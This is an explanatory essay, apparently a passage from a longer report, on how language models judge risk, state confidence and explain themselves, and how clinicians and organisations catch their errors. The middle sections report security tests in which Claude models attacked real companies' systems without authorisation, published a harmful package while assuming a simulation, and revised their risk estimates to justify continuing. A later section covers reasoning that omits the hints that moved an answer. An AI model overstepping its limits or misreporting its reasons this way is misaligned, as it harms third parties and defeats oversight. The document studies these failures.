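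Models can each be consistent and still disagree with one another. Vanderbilt Law School describes an experiment with 158,388 decisions by five models on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can receive full compensation, a classic problem in contract law. When the user was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Legal theorists have defended both positions, so neither model was making a mistake. But a business that asks one of them for advice also gets a stance on the morality of promises, and probably doesn't know that another model would have advised the opposite.

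In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi objects to AI judges even if they always decide correctly. Afrouzi argues that a valid judicial decision must rest on the right kind of reasons, and that a model's verdict is a prediction from correlations in legal texts. The claim about correlations is a form of the associative view, so the same evidence bears on it. The requirement for reasons doesn't depend on that claim, but human judges also fail to meet it whenever their stated reasons differ from what led them to their decision.

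### Attitudes to risk

Unlike a judge, who looks back at events, a commander or a triage nurse has to act before knowing how things will turn out. Two decision-makers with the same facts may act differently because one accepts more risk. Hale (2026) reports in *Understanding How AI Performs in High-Risk Situations* that Eric Jing Du, an engineer at the University of Florida, studies this in language models, partly with military uses in mind. The preprint of this research, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges funding from the US Air Force's research office, but none of its tasks involves combat. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone past obstacles in an unpredictable wind, assigned patients a level of urgency, and divided money between safe and volatile investments.

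In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and also made a decision, which the team placed on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). Suppose two models both send the drone straight ahead. One rated the danger at 20 and the other at 80. The first may have misread the situation, while the second saw the danger and accepted it. To measure acceptance of risk separately from perception, the team fitted a curve E(x), the expected decision at each level of perceived danger x (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and took the area under it:

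risk attitude = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

A higher value means bolder decisions at the same perceived danger. The team first checked whether each model decided consistently. The table gives the share of trials in which a model made its most common decision for a given level of perceived danger.

| Model | Drone | Triage | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 93% | 96% |
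| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 91% | 83% |
| Grok 4 | 78% | 66% | 97% |

Five of the six models also kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model's risk attitude is a stable trait, so testing it in one field helps predict its behaviour in another. But the sixth model, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in triage and investments. An air force that had tested it only on those two tasks would have wrongly expected it to be cautious with the drone. With all six models included, the ranking in the drone task was only weakly related to the rankings in the other two (a correlation of 0.33, not statistically significant).

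Of the three tasks, the drone task is the closest to military work, but its measurements are the weakest. Participants rated the danger after the flight, so a crash could have raised the rating, and the measure of perception was not independent of the participant's actions. The score also counted vertical moves as caution, though a drone sometimes has to move up or down to get round a wall.

The models' attitudes to risk covered a much narrower range than people's, perhaps partly because of training. Du told Hale that attitudes changed significantly when developers trained models on human feedback, and Ouyang and Yun found in 50 models that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues found in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026) that that year's leading models are more consistent than older ones and closer to risk-neutral,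 because they more often choose the option with the best expected value.

Maximising expected value is a general procedure that works the same way for money, patients and missiles, but it may not be what we want in a war. Suppose one plan will certainly kill 20 people and another has a 1% chance of killing 1,000. A risk-neutral adviser would recommend the second plan, because its expected deaths are 10. Many commanders would refuse to take that chance because of their values, not because they had missed a fact.

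The procedure also depends on the probabilities that go into it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have used far more. The alarm fit the familiar pattern of an attack, but the deciding fact was the number of missiles. Measuring a model's attitude to risk doesn't show whether it would have noticed that number. The Florida tasks also don't include an opponent who might misread a cautious move or respond to a bold one, so they offer little evidence about escalation.

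### Tests that reached real companies

Sun and colleagues' distinction between misreading a risk and accepting it matters most when a model acts on its own. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents. In each, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside company, was mistakenly connected to the internet.

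The models reacted differently to what they found. Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its chain of thought that everything around it was simulated while it published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a replica, and stopped its attack only when it recognised a real company's name. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon a task that had become impossible, but another configuration error prevented it from stopping, and it went on to enter a third party's machine.

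In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it shouldn't have relied so much on what the models said. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

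Anthropic documented this bias by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result that the original had seen, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described only about 1% that way. For the research model, while it was weighing the question, the figures were 66% and 31%. So the models could recognise the deciding fact, but seldom did once they had an explanation in which it didn't matter. This is very similar to the car-wash failures, in which models knew where the car was and still recommended walking.

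The models may have learned to assume that they were in a simulation. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias models towards this assumption when they are unsure. It was nearly always right in training, but the models used it as a shortcut in these tests, and it failed in the atypical case where the exercise had reached the real world.

### Misreading the evidence or ignoring it

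If the false belief fully explained the models' behaviour, correcting that belief should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this by replaying the incidents from an intermediate point with one change.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Raised the possibility in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but took the next step about as often (roughly 45%) |
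| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was real | Never published the package by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing an established business | Accessed the company's systems in 67% of replays instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the company was real | Stopped in 100% of replays instead of 5.5% |

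The first row is the main evidence that Mythos 5 was reckless as well as mistaken, since better evidence changed what it said but not what it did. However, it may have raised the possibility that the situation was real while still thinking that a simulation was much more likely. When Anthropic asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the share of replays in which it agreed rose only from 10% to 17%, which is within the margin of error. Even so, somebody who thinks there's a one in ten chance that a gun is loaded shouldn't fire it at a stranger, and Mythos 5 acted as though it could go ahead unless it was certain that the effects would be real.

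Its answers to follow-up questions are more damaging. At one point it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less, though it had received no new information. In cases where it had acknowledged some chance of harm, it retracted this 56% of the time when questioned in this way, and stopped or limited what it was doing only 7% of the time. Its action seems to have been shaping its belief, whereas in an ordinary misjudgement a false belief leads to a bad action. If so, we can't treat perceiving a risk and accepting it as separate steps, as the Florida method does.

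Opus 4.7 is different because it had already identified the company as real, so further proof did not change its behaviour. Nobody had authorised the attack, which should have decided the matter, but the model hardly ever took this into account. It mostly stopped once the researchers told it this. When they asked who exactly had given permission, it answered every time that it had none. This looks mainly like a failure to ask for the deciding fact, though attacking a company it had identified as real without checking for authorisation is also reckless.

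The research model is the clearest example of misreading, because it stopped whenever its own reasoning contained the truth, but it was also under pressure to finish. When Anthropic told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it stopped within four steps of losing its target in every replay. A test on Mythos 5 also shows pressure from the task. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more steps since.

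So both faults were present, in proportions that varied by model. Separating them properly would take fresh runs instead of replays, because a replay begins with harmful steps that the model may just continue. Researchers could independently vary how strong the evidence is that the systems are real and whether the task can be completed honestly. If misreading is the cause, harmful actions should fall as the evidence grows, whether or not there is an honest solution. If recklessness is the cause, harmful actions should be more common when there is no honest solution, even among runs in which the model reports the same probability of doing real harm. The experiment would also need authorised exercises in which carrying on is correct, as in the paired tests described earlier.

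In a second incident, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A false statement about internet access can't have caused those actions. The incident doesn't show what the model believed about those systems, and Anthropic's September assessment doesn't cover it.

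### Rare situations and newer models

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as these four, which involved seven runs in all. Hardly any of the other runs put a model in the same position, so these figures don't show how often models fail in that position. When Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs.

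Two later models did better in the same exercises. Claude Opus 5 took such an action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and both did so only after stating that the environment was fake. These figures are hard to interpret because the models were right, and damaging a simulated system hurts nobody. But a model that acts on this judgement will sometimes mistake a real system for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 did. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Anthropic did all of this research on its own models, and METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate the incidents separately.

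Training seems to affect the bias considerably. Anthropic has built training tasks that are impossible to complete legitimately and that reward a model only for accepting failure. A partly trained version of Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best. After Anthropic trained it further with more of these and similar tasks, its average fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of the tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy and partly because its staff found the version trained without them more usable. It now considers that decision a mistake.

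## Whether anyone can tell that a judgement is wrong

A bank can tolerate a model that wrongly approves the part-time surgeon if somebody notices the mistake before the money goes out. The model's reported confidence might be low, its written reasoning might reveal the mistake, or a person checking the decision might catch it. A shortcut can defeat all three safeguards, because the association that produces a wrong answer can also make it look right.

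### Calibration and the Brier score

If a model is calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The usual way to score stated confidence is the Brier score:

Brier score = mean of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. A wrong answer at 50% confidence scores only 0.25. If a model's true chance of being right is q, its expected score is

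(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

so it does best by stating q. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.21 if it always states 70%, and 0.25 if it always states 90%.

A system can be perfectly calibrated without helping a bank find its errors. The job-title system has 97% confidence in every decision. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.029, but the bank can't use its confidence to tell the 30 errors from the other 970 decisions. Suppose another system makes the same 30 errors, but has 50% confidence in 60 decisions, including all 30 errors, and 100% in the rest. It is also perfectly calibrated, it scores 0.015, and the bank can find every error by checking 60 files. Researchers measure this difference with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The job-title system has an AUROC of 0.5, which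 is no better than chance, and the other system has 0.98.

Calibration can improve a lot while the AUROC hardly moves. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, Martinez (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer 250 medical exam questions as four specialists who disagreed about them. The model then answered questions about its own explanations, with and without seeing them, and the system lowered its confidence when those answers conflicted. Compared with a single unchecked specialist, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.355 to 0.091, but the AUROC rose only from 0.574 to 0.630. The system had mostly become less confident about everything, with its average confidence dropping from 90% to 57%. That was close to its accuracy of 59%, but a doctor still couldn't have reliably told which 41% of the answers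 were wrong.

### Confidence in recent models

Models were overconfident on mARC-QA's misleading medical questions. Tests from 2026 show better results for some newer models, though on different kinds of question.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some were calculations or puzzles about moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random and stating 25% every time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it is newer than the Gemini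 2.5 models that beat it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and the volunteer had nearly the same Brier score, but that score also depends on accuracy, and Gemini was more accurate. It was right on 82.7% of the questions and the volunteer on 70.5%, so if each had stated that percentage as their confidence every time, they would have scored 0.143 and 0.208. Varying their confidence from question to question halved the volunteer's score but cut Gemini's by only a little over a quarter. One volunteer can't represent people in general, but a model can match a person's Brier score without matching that person's sense of which answers are doubtful.

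Models can also decline to answer. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, introduced an index of factual knowledge that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise declining. The best models then scored slightly above 0. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* has since listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Much of this large improvement may come from greater factual knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, so a score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong and declined at most 10%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

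Frequent abstention isn't proof of good judgement either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models under a rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. A model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. So the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the reward for abstaining. In an earlier test that Moon describes, four larger, leading models did abstain more as t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 each would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

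### Probabilities that no rational agent could hold

A hospital might ask a model how likely a disease is and send the doubtful cases to a doctor. This works only if the stated probability reflects whatever drives the model's decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, tested whether it does, without assuming anything about how the model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm. They asked the model for a probability in one conversation. In another, they described the same patient and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

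The main test compares patients to whom the model gives the same probability of disease, say 30%. If that figure reflects everything the model has inferred from the patients' records, its decisions about them shouldn't depend on who has the disease. If it diagnoses the disease more often in those who have it, its decisions use information that the 30% leaves out. No rational agent whose belief was 30% would behave like that, whatever its preferences, even if its choices were somewhat random and it was averse to risk.

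The researchers ran this test on GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using four problems: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model setup and problem failed. Knowing the true diagnosis improved predictions of the model's decision by less than 1% in some combinations and by 23% for DeepSeek-R1 on fever. In 12 of the 16, some inconsistency remained after the researchers accounted for the rest of the patient's record.

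The other tests were mixed:

- A higher stated probability should never make a diagnosis less likely. GPT-5 with high reasoning showed no significant violations, but Llama 4 Scout violated the rule in half of the yes-or-no comparisons on diabetes.
- Probabilities should add up. If a model gives a child a 20% chance of having some symptom, and puts the disease at 60% with the symptom and 10% without it, its overall figure should be 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%. The models typically strayed further from this than a simple statistical model did.
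- The probability shouldn't depend on how the researchers will score it. For most of the models, changing the stated scoring rule mattered about as little as asking the same question again. For Llama 4 Scout it mattered much more.

Yamin and colleagues call many of the deviations mild and think that stated probabilities can still be useful if someone validates them for the task. Some of the inconsistency may be noise. When they asked a model about the same patient several times, its probability estimates had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The decision came from a separate conversation, so it may have rested on a slightly different estimate, which would be enough to fail the main test. More than half of the people in one experiment the paper cites also failed a related test.

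Coherent judgements can also be inaccurate. A model that always gave anxious patients almost no chance of a clot in the lung, and acted on that estimate, could pass all of these tests while missing every clot in those patients.

Someone with access to a model's internal probabilities can use them to estimate its confidence instead of asking the model to state it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for confidence that the researchers derived from the probabilities and then adjusted. Both measures helped predict when a model would abstain. However, the adjustment requires cases with known answers, and the results will mislead if atypical cases are more common in use than among those used for the adjustment.

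### Whether explanations mention what moved the answer

Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on what its models wrote during the security incidents. Its researchers had already studied the problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked a model a multiple-choice question, first without and then with a hint pointing to one of the options. If the model switched to that option, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain was not evidence that the model had disclosed the hint.

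Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged a text hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the variation.

| Hint | Chains of thought that acknowledged it |
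|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% |
| Somebody took this answer from the key without permission | 79% |

The hints that models mentioned least often are the ones most like the information found in ordinary work. A hospital record often contains an earlier diagnosis or a senior colleague's opinion, but rarely a stolen answer key.

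These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count acknowledgements. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% here, compared with 39% in Anthropic's experiment, and Young attributes the gap partly to blunter hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. For the professor hint, a method that began with a search for key phrases gave 97%, while a model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave 54%. A model can easily mention the professor in its chain of thought and then present the answer as if it had reached it independently.

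The final answer a user sees is usually less informative than the chain of thought behind it. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains and 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, puts the overall rate of such mismatches at 55.4%. A bank that shows its staff only the final answer therefore withholds some of the best evidence of what went wrong.

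*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that it may mention a hint in a final check even though the hint played no part in the reasoning. A doctor who rereads the notes because a colleague disagrees, and finds a good reason to change the diagnosis, can honestly give that reason without mentioning the colleague. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint could affect the reasoning, such as leading to plainly bad logic or adding a slight bias at each step that never appears in the text. The researchers propose to tell these apart by restarting the reasoning from different points and comparing the final answers.

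A careful reviewer can spot bad logic, but not a slight bias in which facts the model mentions. Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers, so the chains defending those answers presumably contained an error of fact or logic that an expert could find. But when two diagnoses are both plausible, a model can write a respectable case for either.

A rationale that looks sound is therefore useful when the reader can check all of it. If the model writes "income 12,000, payment 2,000, required income 6,000, so approve", a clerk can confirm every step, and the decision is right however the model reached it. The rationale still doesn't show that the model used the income. When asked how it added two numbers, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one, although its addition circuit worked differently. The clerk learns more from the case of the surgeon who works one day a week, because there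 the model must either reach the right decision or write something false, such as an income or payment that doesn't match the file.

### People who stop saying "I don't know"

Quattrociocchi and colleagues worried that fluent answers lead readers to skip assessing the evidence themselves. Two members of that team have since tested something close to this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. The team picked details that Step 3.5 Flash, the model used in the study, almost always got wrong.

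In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44% and 3%. The later experiments introduced payments for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
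|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, with reminders of the payment | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, with reminders of the payment | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without money at stake, people who had the AI were right about a third as often as those without it (9.2% against 27.5% overall). Yet their confidence, which only one experiment measured, averaged 76 out of 100, against 30 for people without the AI. With money at stake, average confidence was 74 with the AI and 38 without it. Because people with the AI answered more questions and got fewer right, they must have given up some correct answers they would have reached on their own.

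With money at stake, people asked for advice less often and got more answers right, but they remained much less accurate than people without the AI. In the first experiment with payments, people with the AI lost an average of about 6.4 cents per question, compared with 1.3 cents for people without it. People who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who usually gets good answers from AI has a reason to trust it on a question about a film, and several leading models did get most of these questions right. The experiments show that people don't detect this kind of error unaided, which is what matters for review. How people behave with a model that is right 97% of the time remains untested here, though they might trust it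 even more.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

People answering film trivia have little to check the advice against, whereas a physician has training and the patient's notes. But physicians also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should raise doubts.

A randomised trial in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases and optional advice from GPT-4o. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases,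 the drop on those cases averaged about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants consulted the model.

The trial had no group without advice, so part of the 14-point difference may reflect help that the second group didn't get rather than harm from being misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with the same limitation, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience gave some protection, but the most experienced radiologists still followed many of the wrong suggestions.

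In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered each dermatology question alone before they saw the model's answer and its sources, so the study can distinguish when the advice helped from when it harmed. After seeing the advice, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

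When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and nobody assigned the citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their answer may have been readier to see support in a source, and hard questions may produce both more doubt and more persuasive citations. Still, citations are supposed to help readers catch errors, and most of the errors that physicians accepted here came with a citation that seemed to support them.

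### What helps reviewers catch errors

The physicians in Chanda's study resisted wrong advice in 65% of the cases where they had first been right, while people in the film experiments hardly resisted. Committing to an answer beforehand may have helped the physicians, but the groups and questions were too different to tell. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial that tested the order more directly. Physicians got the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own, and both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with ordinary resources. That supports using AI as a second opinion, but the summary doesn't include figures for how many of the AI's errors were caught under each arrangement.

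A reviewer who rejects everything unfamiliar would catch the model's errors but also lose most of its benefit. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models) reports a randomised study of 101 American physicians, who wrote plans for real patients whose doctors had asked a specialist for advice. Help from GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but they often left out good suggestions from the model and still scored below leading models working alone. If the physicians had adopted those suggestions, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and those of the models alone.

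The same study tested models working without physicians and found that more than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Omissions are especially hard to catch by reading an answer, because every sentence in it may be correct. A reviewer has to think of the missing test independently, which is a good reason to form an opinion before reading the model's answer.

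A second model can help detect wrong judgements. In Wu and colleagues' tests, teams of models made fewer errors than single general-purpose models, and when two models disagree, at least one must be wrong. But the comparison of 71 models found that models often share their errors, and a second model can't expose an error that it shares. One would most expect both models to make the same mistake in atypical cases that contain a strong familiar pattern.

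A hospital can test whether its safeguards work by including answers it knows are wrong among the cases its reviewers check. These answers should be fluent, cite real sources and fit the familiar pattern, since reviewers who catch only obvious mistakes would miss the errors that a shortcut produces.

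## How practitioners decide whether a task can tolerate the weakness

Reviewers catch some of a model's errors and miss others. Whether to use the model therefore depends on how many errors get through and how much harm they do, and an organisation can estimate both by answering these questions in order:

1. Which facts decide the case?
2. How often do atypical cases occur?
3. Can anyone check an answer before it does harm?
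4. What does an error cost, and can anyone undo it?
5. How well does the present decision-maker do?
6. How does the model perform in tests on the organisation's own cases?
7. How much should the model decide alone, and how soon?

Existing rules and pilot schemes cover most of these steps, though no regulator requires this exact sequence. Suppose a clinic wants a language model to handle requests to renew lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. The model would read each request and the patient's record, then renew the prescription or refuse.

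### Deciding facts and atypical cases

Most requests to renew lisinopril come from patients whose health hasn't changed, and these should be approved. But the right answer changes if the patient is pregnant, because lisinopril can harm a fetus, or if she has had swelling in the face or throat after taking the drug or has a new prescription that interacts dangerously with it. The rest of such a patient's record may look like a routine renewal.

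Writing down the deciding facts also shows whether the model will receive them. If neither the request form nor the record mentions pregnancy, the model can't take it into account, however well it reasons, and the clinic has to add a question to the form. Utah has such a list for Doctronic's AI, which renews prescriptions for chronic conditions in a state pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the AI must verify the medication, screen for new side effects, check for drug interactions and allergies, and assess whether the treatment still works.

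To estimate how often atypical cases occur, the clinic could have physicians reread 1,000 past requests and count those in which such a fact made renewal wrong. If they find 50, the estimated share is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6 to 6.4%. The true share is probably higher, because the physicians will see a request as routine if nobody recorded the pregnancy.

Now suppose the model gets 1% of typical cases and 40% of atypical cases wrong. Its overall error rate is

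0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 2.95%

About two thirds of these errors fall in the 5% of cases that are atypical. If atypical cases rise to 20% of the total, the error rate becomes

0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 8.8%

although the model hasn't changed at all. The share could rise because the clinic extends the service to older patients who take many drugs. It could also rise because of the service itself, if patients who want to avoid a physician's questions prefer to renew online.

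### What errors cost, and what checking costs

The clinic can combine the error rate with the effect of review in one formula:

expected cost per case = e(1 − c)L + R

Here e is the error rate, c is the share of errors that review catches, L is the loss from an uncaught error, and R is the physician time needed to review one case. Let R be 1 and L be 50. If the model decides alone, the expected loss is 0.0295 × 50, or about 1.5 per request. If a physician reviews every decision and catches 60% of the errors, the expected loss from errors falls to 0.6, but the review adds 1, for a total of 1.6. Review is worthwhile only when e is above 3.3%, which happens once atypical cases exceed about 6% of requests. The clinic estimates that share at 3.6 to 6.4%, a range too wide to show whether review is worthwhile.

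The comparison should also include the physicians who make these decisions now. Suppose that, without the model, they get 2% of typical cases and 10% of atypical cases wrong. The clinic could also split the work. A simple program could send a request to a physician if the record has changed since the last renewal, and leave the rest to the model. Suppose this program picks out 80% of the atypical cases, along with about 6% of the typical ones.

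| Arrangement | Cost per request, 5% atypical | Cost per request, 20% atypical |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Model, with a physician reviewing every decision | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Physician alone | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Changed records to a physician, the rest to the model | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Splitting the work is cheapest in both columns because the physician spends most of their time on the cases that need it. But the program can only look for facts that someone has named, which is a practical reason to start with those facts.

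The share of errors that review catches, 60% in the table, can fall as atypical cases become more common. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of errors in typical cases but 43% in atypical ones, where the model's answer fits a pattern they also find familiar. They then catch 60% of all errors when atypical cases make up 5% of requests, but only 48% when atypical cases make up 20%. At 20%, the cost rises to 3.3 instead of 2.8, and the clinic would do better to have physicians decide without the model.

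The loss of 50 assigned to an uncaught error is a value judgement that data cannot supply. If the clinic thinks an uncaught error is 500 times as bad as spending a physician's time on one request, and 5% of requests are atypical, reviewing everything has the lowest expected loss of the four arrangements, at 6.9 per request compared with 9.2 for splitting the work. Errors also differ in how easily they can be corrected. When the model wrongly refuses a typical request, the patient can complain and have tablets within days, but when it wrongly renews an atypical one, the harm to a fetus may be irreversible. If a needless refusal counts as a loss of only 2 and a wrong renewal as 50, atypical cases account for 98% of the expected loss from letting the model decide alone.

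The right comparison also depends on what care patients would get otherwise. Luis Wenus, head of the company behind a newer Utah pilot, argues that AI matters most for people who would go without care. His argument is fair for patients who can't see a doctor, but much weaker for those who can. If every clinic in a region uses the same model, the comparison should also include the harm from shared errors.

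### When the model should pass a case on

Instead of fixing in advance which requests go to a physician, the clinic could let the model's confidence decide. This is deferral, and the threshold follows from the costs. If the model's chance of being right is p, deciding costs (1 − p)L on average. Passing the case on costs D. The model should therefore decide only when (1 − p)L is less than D, which means when

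p > 1 − D / L

If an error is 50 times as bad as a deferral, the model's confidence threshold for deciding a case is 1 − 1/50, or 98%. This assumes the physician is always right. If physicians get 10% of the deferred cases wrong, the expected loss from a deferral rises from 1 to 1 + 0.10 × 50 = 6, and the threshold falls to 1 − 6/50, or 88%. A clinic that ignored its physicians' errors would send them too many cases.

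The rule works only if the stated confidence is calibrated, and calibration over all requests together isn't enough. Three versions of the clinic's model, all with the same errors, show why:

- One states 99% in typical cases and 60% in atypical ones, which matches its actual accuracy in each. It decides the typical cases and defers the rest, for a cost of about 0.8 per request, counting the physicians' errors.
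- Another states 97% every time. That matches its overall accuracy almost exactly, but at a threshold of 98% it defers every request, and the clinic has gained nothing.
- The third states 99% every time. Its average confidence is only two points too high, yet it never defers, and each atypical case that it decides costs 20 on average.

A clinic that plans to rely on deferral should check calibration separately in atypical cases. Current models give reason for caution, since those Moon tested hardly changed how often they abstained when the stated reward changed. Until a model passes the calibration check, a written rule such as "any change in the record goes to a physician" is safer than a confidence threshold, because the clinic can verify that the rule works.

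### How many tests are enough

All these calculations need error rates, and the clinic has to measure them. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

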